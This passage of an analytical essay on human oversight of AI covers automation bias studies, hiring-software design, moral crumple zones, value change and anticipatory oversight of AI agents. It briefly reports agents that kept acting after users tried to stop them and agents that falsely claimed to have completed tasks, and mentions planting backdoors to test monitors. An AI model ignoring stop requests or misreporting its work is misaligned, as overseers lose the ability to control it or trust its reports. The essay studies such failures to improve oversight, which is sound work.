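Automation bias adds to the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It can lead people to overlook a problem the system has not flagged, or to act on wrong advice. In hiring, overlooking a problem is the more dangerous error if recruiters look only at applicants above the pass mark.

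People sometimes have too little time to use the control a design gives them. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reported on 26 drivers who took back control from an automated car in a simulator, at about 70 miles an hour and with no emergency. The drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and reading beforehand slowed them down. At that speed, the fastest would have travelled about 60 metres before taking over and the slowest about 800. Drivers react faster when the situation is urgent, but a design that allows only enough time for the average driver will still give slower drivers too little.

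Organisations can also make it harder to disagree with software than to agree with it. A recruiter who overrides the software may have to explain why, while one who agrees usually goes on to the next case.

### When the advice is wrong

Some of the largest effects come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

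| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of these cases wrong. The figures show how strongly a trusted suggestion can influence an expert. They do not predict error rates in practice, because the experimenters invented the suggestions and few hospitals would buy a product that was wrong in 30% of cases.

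Teachers in Greece faced a much easier task. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 of them a student's exercise with a list of which of the five answers were correct. Every exercise came with a mark of 5 out of 10, but some teachers saw work that deserved 8 and others saw work that deserved 2. The experimenters told half the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and half that an AI had.

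When the mark was too harsh, teachers' grades ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought the mark came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened this gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. This asymmetry is bad for wrongly rejected applicants, because a wrongful rejection is a harsh mark. The effect is modest, though, and teachers also left much of the error uncorrected when they thought it was a colleague's.

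People who oversee AI agents have to check whole pieces of work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and faulty in four. In two of the faulty tasks, the fault made the automatic checks fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. The checks did not reveal the fault in the other two. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

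The participants fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An employer therefore learns very little by asking a reviewer whether she is sure. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden faults and beginners fixed 17%, although each group had only a handful of people. Experience with AI agents made no difference to how often participants fixed the fault.

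People can also rely too little on AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, so the predictions did not improve their performance on average, although information about the patient's context did. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people both responded too little to the AI's predictions and put in less effort when the AI was confident.

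The strength of automation bias may depend on who takes part in the study. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that many participants have had no reason to care. Several experiments that found the bias asked online workers to judge matters they knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The four studies in the survey that found no bias all used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. This is a fair criticism of the older experiments, but expertise seems to reduce the bias without removing it, since the radiologists and teachers were also judging material from their own professions.

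### Recruiters with a discriminatory adviser

The experiment closest to the hiring example is in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game that measured whether they repaid a loan. They then trained AI models to predict these results. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" models used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly.

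Next, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking chose between applicants in twelve pairs. One group had no AI, another had the fair AI, and the third had the generic one. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose performed well. The third group's instructions included a warning that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate, and their screen showed how many plus or minus signs each applicant received for gender and nationality.

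The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

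The advice still changed who got chosen. Professionals without AI somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians. The overseers rejected much of the advice but did not remove the bias from the rest. A high override rate therefore does not show that decisions are fair, though an employer could report it as proof of independent review.

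The professionals were also biased. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians preferred Italian ones, and neither AI weakened the link between a person's stated preferences and their choices. The overseers did not make the discriminatory AI's results fair, but the experiment does not show whether they made them better or worse, because it did not directly compare their decisions with those of an AI working alone.

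Thirteen of the professionals later joined interviews and workshops. They saw their role as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted to know when they should override an AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. That would help recruiters who want to be fair, but if a recruiter thinks her job is to apply company policy and that policy is biased, the company needs to change the policy.

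### What changes in design do to error detection

#### Explanations

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 101 American radiologists each assessed 20 cases. The trial compared three forms of AI advice: a bare diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, and a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a bare diagnosis.

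The benefit of explanations is less clear when good advice is separated from bad. When the AI was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed its advice 30% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw only a diagnosis. Those who saw the ranked list accepted the wrong first answer in 63% to 80% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped physicians correct the AI's errors, but these figures suggest that it mostly helped them use correct advice. The AI was also right slightly more often when it had to reason step by step. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* likewise found that showing physicians a model's reasoning did not reduce the influence of its biased answers.

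An employer that wants better hiring decisions overall might therefore buy explanations. One that wants recruiters to catch wrongful rejections needs something more.

#### Forced questions and delays

Designers can also interrupt people before they accept an AI's output. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that did this, including one with a compulsory wait before the advice appeared. They found less overreliance with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but people disliked the designs that reduced overreliance most.

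In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested compulsory questions with 214 people reviewing an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, others had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither. The group that looked for assumptions accepted flawed drafts least often, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the group that considered changes, not the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and tasks, however, the odds that someone looking for assumptions judged a draft correctly were less than half of those in the control group. A designer should test such questions in a hiring system before adopting them there.

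#### Making correction easy

Making an AI's suggestions as easy to correct as to accept is a less ambitious change with more consistent support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If a recruiter can confirm a rejection by the software with one click but has to write a paragraph to reverse it, the design favours accepting the rejection. The employer could require a reason in both cases or in neither.

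#### Planted errors

Planting errors is a good way to measure whether people exercise their control over a system. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors overall, 29% when the rating was two points off and 55% when it was four points off. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

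Applied to the 600 rejections a day in the constructed example, of which 30 were wrong, these rates would give the following result:

- Wrongful rejections caught: 30 × 0.44 ≈ 13
- Sound rejections questioned: 570 × 0.10 = 57

About four out of five objections would be mistaken. A recruiter who learns this may stop objecting, even though an unnecessary second look does much less harm than an unjust rejection.

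The experts in *EduPanel* rarely changed their own ratings, revising only 21% even on the planted errors. An employer that counts how often recruiters express doubt will therefore overestimate how often applicants get a different result. The test should measure whether recruiters change their decisions about whom to invite to interview.

It is less clear that planted errors also make people more careful. In the programming study, a visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only for a short time. They fixed 12 of the 24 hidden faults that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it could easily be too low. The share of hidden faults fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results. Dissanayake and colleagues gave everyone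 this feedback, so the rise may be due to practice rather than the feedback. If the effect of a failure fades this fast, an employer would have to plant errors often and tell recruiters immediately when they miss one.

#### Time and workload

The evidence for workload limits is indirect. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed a hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. Some of that difference must be the time the repair took, so five more minutes would not necessarily have helped them find the faults they missed. They also spent 62% of their time not typing when they fixed the fault and 43% when they missed it, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. A workload limit gives people the chance to think, but the employer needs to plant errors to find out whether they use that time to check the work.

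### Should the law stop asking for human overseers?

In 2022 the legal and technology scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some banned decisions made solely by machines, some stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" human input. Green concluded that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms seem acceptable to use. Vendors and agencies can blame the human overseer when something goes wrong.

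He proposed reversing the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it before the agency adopted it.

The experiments support much of Green's first conclusion. Overseers who catch 39% or 44% of errors are useful, but they are a weaker safeguard than a phrase like "a human checks every decision" suggests. Green's proposal lets agencies keep human review but requires them to measure how well it works, which supporters of designed control should also want.

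*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, gives a more constructive answer. In their view, a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. Applied to the recruiter, the conditions might look like this:

| Condition | What the recruiter needs | How she might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change the result | The rejection letters go out before she has finished |
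| Epistemic access | Enough understanding of the case and the software | She sees a low score for conscientiousness but not that accent lowered it |
| Self-control | The ability to act on her own judgement | After four hours she is approving cases by rote |
| Fitting intentions | The will to do what the role is for | She wants to please a manager who dislikes overrides |

The first three conditions resemble the usual conditions of moral responsibility, so the list also helps to decide who is to blame. If the recruiter lacks any of them, one should look first at whoever designed her job, but if she has all three and does not care, she can fairly be blamed herself. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls job design an overlooked part of AI oversight, which usually gets less attention than the screen.

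The programmers who missed hidden faults are a difficult case for this account. They could read and edit every line of code, they had the requirements in front of them, and nothing suggests that they were unwilling. If we say they lacked epistemic access because they did not notice the faults, we can call people effective only after they have succeeded, and an employer cannot use the account to predict who will succeed. It seems better to use the four conditions as a checklist for designing the role, and then to test whether the overseer is effective. Sterz and colleagues allow that how much knowledge and power an overseer needs depends on the setting.

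Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define effective oversight as oversight that reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They divide the work among people who check single outputs as they appear, people who examine how the system behaves over many cases, and compliance officers who enforce the rules. This division matters because a recruiter who watches one rejected applicant cannot see the bias towards a regional accent, but an analyst with a month of results by region might find it in an afternoon. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the means.

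AI agents make it even harder to review every decision. In 17 of the 42 incidents classified in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), the agent continued after the user had tried to stop it, so the user lacked causal power however attentive they were. Baum and colleagues argue that approving each action would defeat the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing broad patterns comes too late to prevent some harms. They want people to do more of the work beforehand by setting rules, values and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask, then revise these after inspecting what it did. People would then not have to watch the agent constantly. But a person who writes the rules badly may feel in control while the agent causes problems by following them, and someone still has to read the agent's logs.

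People can provide a kind of check that more software would not. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) counted who caught whose errors in three experiments run by one person and a team of AI agents. The human's catches made up between 8% and 18% of all corrections. The agents tended to find problems in code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense. In these experiments, the person was useful alongside the agents but would have been a poor choice as the only check.

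### The moral crumple zone

Even where people have little control, others may blame them as if they had a lot. Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. In her account, blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's airspeed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but Elish argues that an account of only those mistakes leaves out how automation had eroded their skills and then returned control to them at the worst moment, much as Bainbridge had warned.

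Experiments suggest that observers sometimes divide blame this way. Edmond Awad and colleagues reported in 2020 how people judged crashes of cars that a human and a machine control together. People put more blame on whichever one had made an error, but when both had, they blamed the machine less than the human. Failed oversight is nearly always the second case, because the software makes a mistake and the recruiter then fails to correct it. Adding a reviewer could therefore reduce the blame on the vendor, even if she had no realistic chance of catching the error.

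Blame can also move from a company to its machine. Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, told 347 Americans about a farming company whose robot uses a fertiliser despite knowing of a 20% risk that it will pollute the groundwater. Participants blamed the robot much more if it had concepts such as human health and could form hypotheses about what people were thinking. They also judged the company's decision to use such a robot less wrong and less reckless, and blamed the company slightly less, though this last difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

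Kneer and Stuart conclude that people may transfer blame from owners to sophisticated machines. The evidence that people blame the machine, as some of Friedman and Millett's students did in 1995, is stronger than the evidence that they then blame the owner less. Still, a vendor that advertises how well its software "understands" applicants might make its customers look less culpable.

Overseers judge their own part in an accident by the choices they had. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to its crash than those who had one. An overseer in a moral crumple zone may therefore sincerely deny responsibility while the public insists on it. In this experiment, the overseer's view fits the theories of responsibility better than the public's does.

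Companies can encourage the public's view through what they tell users. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) quotes OpenAI telling users of its agent that "you're always in control". The assurance rests on features such as permission requests and a way to interrupt the agent. These features are useful, but Data & Society object that builders must deliberately design mechanisms that make oversight possible, and that using them takes work. A user who gets forty permission requests in an hour can be blamed for any of those forty decisions.

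### Where control works, and a trial for the rest

Designed control works best when the failure is visible, the person has time to act and the action reliably takes effect. A stop button for a batch of letters can meet all three conditions. A person can also add a lot when they have information the machine lacks, as the radiologists did about the patient's context. There is much weaker evidence that a reviewer can find rare, plausible errors in a long list using only the software's account of each case. A driver who must take over within two seconds is in an even worse position. In such cases, designers should rely on safer defaults, limits on use and checks across many decisions, and should not name the reviewer as responsible for the errors that get through.

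For hiring, the unsettled question is whether a better-designed job would turn the reviewer into a real safeguard. A trial could find out. Researchers would create fictional applicants, some of whom the software wrongly proposes to reject, and mix them with the real ones, so that no real applicant suffers. They would then assign recruiters at random to one of four groups:

| | Recruiter sees the score first | Recruiter records a judgement first |
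|---|---|---|
| Usual workload | Current practice | Tests independent judgement |
| Limited workload | Tests time | Tests both |

The main result would be the share of wrongful rejections that recruiters reverse before the letter goes out. The researchers would also count the correct rejections that recruiters reverse, and compare all four groups with the software working alone, since reviewers can add bias as well as remove it. Some of the planted errors should depend on the applicant's accent, and no one should tell the recruiters this. The trial should last at least six months, because recruiters who stay attentive for an afternoon in a laboratory may not do so over months of routine work.

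A large employer or a few recruitment agencies could run a large enough study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of errors caught, two groups would need about 97 planted errors each if every decision were independent. But decisions by the same recruiter are correlated, since a careful recruiter tends to be careful throughout. If each recruiter sees ten planted errors and the correlation between decisions by the same recruiter is 0.2, the number has to grow by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to about 272 errors, or 28 recruiters, per group.

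*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a similar test for companies that develop AI. It would measure the share of planted flaws, such as a back door in code, that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss, along with the time from an agent's action to its repair. Employers should decide before such a trial what detection rate would justify calling the reviewers a safeguard. Otherwise a company whose recruiters catch 45% of the errors will be tempted to decide afterwards that 45% is enough.

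## Whether design commitments last once a system is in use

Suppose an employer runs such a trial, finds an arrangement in which recruiters catch nine in ten planted errors, and adopts it. The result holds for the software, recruiters and applicants involved during those six months. A year later the vendor may have retrained the software, and the manager who cared about the trial may have moved to another job.

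### The Collingridge dilemma

The Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, a researcher in science and technology studies, is that a design is easy to change only while its effects are unknown. In his example, it was easy in 1908 to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution.

Value-sensitive design (VSD) faces this dilemma because it is meant to start early. According to Pozzi and Tacq (2024, *From design intentions to critical practice*), VSD asks designers to specify values at the earliest point of project planning and derive technical specifications from them. Designers therefore make most of their commitments when they know least about the system's effects. Repeating the three investigations would help, but few projects do this, and most of those stop when the product ships.

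To keep technology under control, Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can correct later, keep several technical options open, and manage entrenchment, the process by which a society comes to depend on a technology (Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). For the employer, entrenchment begins when it dismisses the recruiters who know how to hire without the software. The off switch still works after that, but the employer can't practically use it because no one left knows how to hire without the software. If the employer kept hiring for some jobs without the software, it would pay more each year but could still switch the software off and keep hiring.

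### How a commitment lapses

Retraining the software is the most obvious way a system can lose a value that was designed into it. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, imagine a tax office that uses a neural network to choose which tax returns to scrutinise further. Its designers exclude ethnicity from the data, along with postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They also check the training data. But if the network keeps learning from which checks uncover fraud, it may start to behave as if it followed a biased rule, even though nobody wrote one and nobody could find it by inspecting the network. The designers could make this less likely by having the network optimise for fairness as well as fraud detection.

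An AI system that loses a value in this way "disembodies" it, to use the term from van de Poel's *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences* (2023). The interview software could do this even if nobody is careless. Suppose the vendor removes the bias towards a regional accent by scoring only written transcripts. A year later, the vendor retrains the software on recent hires, and the software learns to reward regional turns of phrase.

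Van de Poel traces unintended consequences to three causes: designers can take too little care, they can lack knowledge that no reasonable amount of care would have given them, or the outcome can depend on events and choices that have not happened yet. Designing for values mainly means taking more care, so it helps least with the other two causes, which play a larger part in systems that learn.

A commitment can also lapse without any change to the code. A manager who bought the software to shortlist trainees may start using it to decide whom to promote, although nobody has tested it for that. Success can also undermine a commitment. Van de Poel mentions the rebound effect, in which an efficient product costs less to run, so people use it more and cancel the energy saving. If software makes screening cheaper, the employer may advertise more widely and attract twice as many applicants for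 the same recruiters to review.

In the constructed hiring example, two recruiters who spend five minutes on each case can review 24% of 600 daily rejections. The share falls to 12% if one recruiter leaves and the company does not replace her, or if both stay and the number of rejections doubles. Nobody has decided to give up human control in either case, and the override button works as well as before.

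### When the values change

People's values may change even when the software, its use and the staff stay the same. Van de Poel's list of five kinds of value change goes back to *Design for value change* (2018), which observed that the VSD literature had paid little attention to changes during a system's use. The examples in the middle column come from *Value Change and Technological Design* (Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023), and those in the last column are invented.

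| Kind of change | Example | What might happen in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability became a core value in energy technology | People come to value being judged by a person, however accurate the software is |
| A known value becomes relevant to a technology | Studies linked wind-turbine noise to health problems among people living nearby | Recorded interviews turn out to make some applicants ill with anxiety |
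| Priorities change | Car designers first protected the people inside, then gave more weight to pedestrians and cyclists | Fairness comes to matter more than speed |
| The meaning of a value changes | Google Glass felt intrusive even when it was not recording, so privacy had to cover shared space as well as data | "Control" comes to mean setting the rules for an AI agent instead of approving its decisions |
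| The specification changes | The European Union outlawed battery cages, so farmers had to house hens differently | A regulator requires a reason with every rejection |

The categories overlap. Van Der Weij and colleagues note that the change in car design could also count as a new specification of safety.

These changes can come from new information, new experiences or new moral problems. A mere change of opinion is different, because applicants have the same claim to fair treatment even if the company's managers stop caring about fairness. Van Der Weij and colleagues restrict designers to values that moral reasons support, which is useful because "our values have changed" would otherwise be a convenient excuse for dropping an expensive safeguard. The example about the meaning of control deserves particular suspicion. It may be an honest response to a new technology, but it may also be a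 cheaper service under the old name.

### Monitoring, redesign and adaptable designs

Supporters of design for values reply that designers should plan for change. One method is to write scenarios that describe present moral views, the controversies a technology might cause, and how people might settle them. But in *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026), designers consistently struggled to anticipate how values would shift as systems adapted to new users and contexts.

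Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend trying a technology on a small scale first, then monitoring it and redesigning it where necessary for as long as people use it. Umbrello and van de Poel call for the same with AI, extending value-sensitive design to a system's whole life cycle.

Designers can plan for later changes. An adaptable product can be altered by its users, like an app with settings. A product that is flexible in use can be used in several ways without being altered, like a manually adjustable thermostat. A value-robust design stays good enough even if people later rank or interpret the values differently.

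Van Der Weij and colleagues suggest finding a value-robust design by choosing the option with the best average score across possible sets of values. But that option may not meet their own requirement that the design stay good enough. Suppose one hiring design scores 10 if speed matters most, 7 if fairness does and 1 if explanation does, while another scores 5, 6 and 6. The first has the higher average, 6 against about 5.7, but it fails badly if people come to care most about explanation. An employer that wants control to last should set a minimum score for every set of values before comparing averages.

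Adaptability is also risky, because an employer who can adjust the minimum review time can set it to ten seconds. To address this, van de Poel proposes "meta-values" for how the system evolves, including reversibility, monitorability and accountability, which no later adaptation may remove. Engineers would build them in as hard constraints, for example by making the system store earlier versions of itself so that people can restore them. He leaves out fairness because what counts as fair depends more on context and may change.

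Some researchers want to give the machine moral reasoning so that it can keep its own development within bounds. Van de Poel objects that nobody knows how to build this reliably, and that a more complex system may produce more surprises. He would leave room for people to intervene, though not everywhere. For example, few people will miss the freedom to run a chain saw without holding it with both hands.

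Van de Poel asks only that the system's evolution be reversible, since reversing all its effects would be impossible. For example, a vendor can restore the March version of its interview software in an afternoon, but that won't give interviews to the people the April version rejected or bring back a recruiter who has left.

### Design or a standing duty?

This stretches the word "design". If every later inspection, budget and appointment counts as design, the claim that design can secure responsibility is true by definition and therefore uninformative. Before release, designers can build logs, stored versions and a way to suspend the system, but someone has to read the logs once the system is in use. Those readers need paid time and the authority to act on what they find, so monitoring is a standing duty of the institutions that supply and use the system.

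Van de Poel seems to accept much of this. He calls for new institutions for experimenting responsibly with AI, and in his later account of design for values he concedes that the field needs to pay more attention to how people use, operate and maintain technology.

It is often unclear who has the duty to uphold design commitments once a system is in use. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a three-day workshop of 30 experts in Valencia. They leave several questions to future research, including when a single certification is enough, who watches for drift after release, who may suspend approval, and how the overseers' duties change when someone updates an AI agent or connects it to new tools.

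Without waiting for the research, an employer could require the vendor by contract to give notice before each retraining. It could also make its approval of the software expire every six months or whenever the vendor changes it. If nobody renewed the approval, the software would stop. The employer would then bear the consequences of forgetting, which fall on applicants when approval is open-ended. A busy manager could still renew the approval without reviewing the software.

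### Agents whose uses nobody can list

The designers of the interview software at least knew what it was for. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list its uses, and an AI agent built on one may take dozens of small actions an hour. For such agents, Baum and colleagues want people to do much of the overseeing in advance, which they call anticipatory oversight. The person who delegates the work, whom they call the principal, writes a "normative agenda" before the agent acts. For the research-group leader whose agent manages her correspondence, it might contain:

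- Purposes: answer routine messages and arrange meetings, giving urgent requests priority.
- Authorisation boundaries: decline meetings if necessary, but never send unpublished manuscripts outside the group.
- Considerations: she has a commitment to her students, which should count when no rule settles the case.
- Escalation triggers: stop and ask if the agent is uncertain, the situation is new, the stakes are high or a pattern is drifting.

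A human secretary would learn much of this by working in the group, and the group leader could check by asking him whether he understood why something mattered. She cannot rely on this with an agent, so she has to write down the distal reasons that a colleague would absorb. She can start from her roles. As a supervisor she owes her students time, and as an employee she must respect the institution's confidentiality rules. Her roles can conflict, for instance when a student needs her urgently on the day a report is due to her funder.

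The example shows why approving single actions may not be enough. Students tend to ask at short notice, when a collaborator or journalist already has the slot, so the agent has a decent reason for each refusal. Someone would have to look at the whole week to see that the agent refuses mostly students. The agent may also forward a manuscript to half a dozen people, each with a plausible reason to see it, until confidential work is circulating widely.

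An escalation trigger can catch such a pattern, but it will also raise some false alarms. Suppose ten students a week ask for a meeting and the leader would accept a refusal rate of about 30%. She tells the agent to stop and ask her once it has refused six requests in one week. If each request is independent, chance will set off the trigger in about 5% of weeks, or two or three times a year. If the agent has drifted to refusing 60% of requests, the trigger will go off in 63% of weeks, with a 98% chance of going off at least once within four weeks. A lower threshold would catch the drift sooner but interrupt her more often.

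After each period of work, she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. She may discover a commitment she had never written down, or a conflict she had left the agent to settle. People affected by the agent's actions may also object to something she had not considered. Baum and colleagues call this cycle a spiral, because each round should refine the agenda further.

The agenda has no effect unless something makes the agent follow it. Developers can train the agent to respond to reasons, restrict the tools it can use, and surround it with monitors that stop it or call a person. Baum and colleagues add three requirements for the technology. It must be able to represent reasons with exceptions instead of a flat list of rules. People must be able to compare the agent's record with the agenda, including patterns over many actions. Revisions must take effect reliably, before the next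 inspection.

Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways in which this can fail, and each points to someone who must answer.

| Failure | How it might happen to the group leader | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | She never writes down that students matter | The leader |
| Translation | She writes it down, but the system reduces it to a rule about messages containing the word "student" | The provider of the agent |
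| Compliance | The system represents her commitment correctly, but the agent ignores it during a long exchange | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody compares the week's refusals with the agenda | The leader if she skipped the check, the provider if its logs are unreadable |

If the agent causes harm although nothing on this list went wrong, the leader is still strictly answerable, but not to blame. This division is more useful than the usual complaint that responsibility for agents is spread too thinly. However, Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single person in charge, and leave out agents that negotiate with one another and principals that are institutions. An employer is an institution, so it would also have to decide whose agenda the agent follows and who inherits it when that person leaves.

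### An illusion of control

One objection is that the agenda, the inspection records and the list of revisions would look like control even if nobody exercised any. A company could copy an agenda from a template and file its logs unread. Baum and colleagues concede that their framework cannot prevent this, but argue that it makes the pretence identifiable. A real agenda gives reasons and exceptions, unlike a compliance form, and a real inspection involves studying a week's pattern rather than just filing it.

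Someone has to look for the difference to see it, preferably someone from outside the company. An auditor could change one item in a copy of the agenda, such as the priority of student requests, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes in a simulation. If it does not, the agent is not tracking the agenda. The auditor could also plant a bad pattern in a practice log and see whether the leader notices. Neither test should rely on the agent's account of its work, because some of the agents in the *Agents of Chaos* case studies reported that they had completed tasks when they had not.

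Baum and colleagues accept that people should postpone a high-risk use of agents if it needs this kind of oversight and current technology cannot support it. They think the record of deployed agents suggests the technology is not ready. A company that finds this too strict would have to show that some other form of oversight works for its agent.

### When a customer rejects the limits

A developer may want to keep limits that its customer wants to remove. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul reports in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* that in February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused a request from the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to drop its restrictions on using its model Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In March the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which kept its products out of military contracts. A Californian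 court struck down a parallel designation in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to do so.

Anthropic had written these limits into its terms of use, so they depended on the customer's consent in a way that a technical restriction might not. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court gave weight to the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send out updates, although the government had by then dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version after deployment. Lifelong redesign requires a developer to have some power to change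 its system, but an army or a hospital has reason to fear changes it did not choose. A contract could give the developer the right to propose updates and the customer the right to test and refuse them. The contract would still have to specify who decides when the two disagree about what the system is for.

### Records that would show whether control lasts

A written policy is poor evidence that control has lasted. Jenkins and colleagues point out that software documentation often becomes obsolete or inconsistent with the program it describes, and a company has even less reason to update a document that makes it look good. Repeating the same measurements while the system is in use gives better evidence. The following records are invented and assume 600 proposed rejections a day and six hours of reviewing per recruiter.

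| Record | January | June | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | A recruiter reviews every rejection | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Software version | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Recruiters reviewing | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Minutes available per case | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 50 | 46 | 38 | 24 |
| Score gap between two accents giving the same answers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Success rate of applicants from other regions, relative to locals | 98% | 97% | 70% |

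In January, recruiters catch at least 45 of 50 planted errors, as the employer requires. By June they do not, and the staffing figures suggest why. The last two rows show a separate problem. In December, far fewer outsiders get through, but the accent test still finds nothing because it looks for the old fault. The drop could reflect a weaker group of applicants, but it coincides with the new version, which is a good reason to look for a new fault, such as one involving the regional turns of phrase.

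For an agent, the equivalent records would include each version of the agenda and who approved it, the tools and permissions the agent had at the time, how often it escalated to people, and how long they took to respond. A regular drill could show whether the stop function still works. The employer should also keep a list of what people use the system for and compare that list with the uses it approved.

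Detailed records can threaten privacy, since a log good enough to reconstruct an agent's mistake may contain a patient's history or a student's private messages. Jenkins and colleagues suggest layered audit trails, role-based access, and keeping evidence of incidents longer than routine data. An employer could publish the monthly figures and open individual files only after a complaint. The records should be kept by someone other than the manager whose staff cuts appear in the table.

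## How law assigns responsibility when designed control fails

Records like these become evidence if a rejected applicant takes a case to a regulator or a court. The designers may have given a recruiter an override and expected her to answer for how she used it, but a judge does not have to hold the recruiter responsible. Lawmakers in the European Union and Britain have written rules that divide responsibility between those who build automated systems and those who use them. American courts have had to divide responsibility after fatal crashes, mostly without such rules.

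### What the AI Act requires of providers

The EU's AI Act splits the work of human oversight between the provider, which puts a high-risk system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In the hiring case, the vendor is the provider and the employer is the deployer. *Article 14*, the Act's oversight rule, sets out the provider's part.

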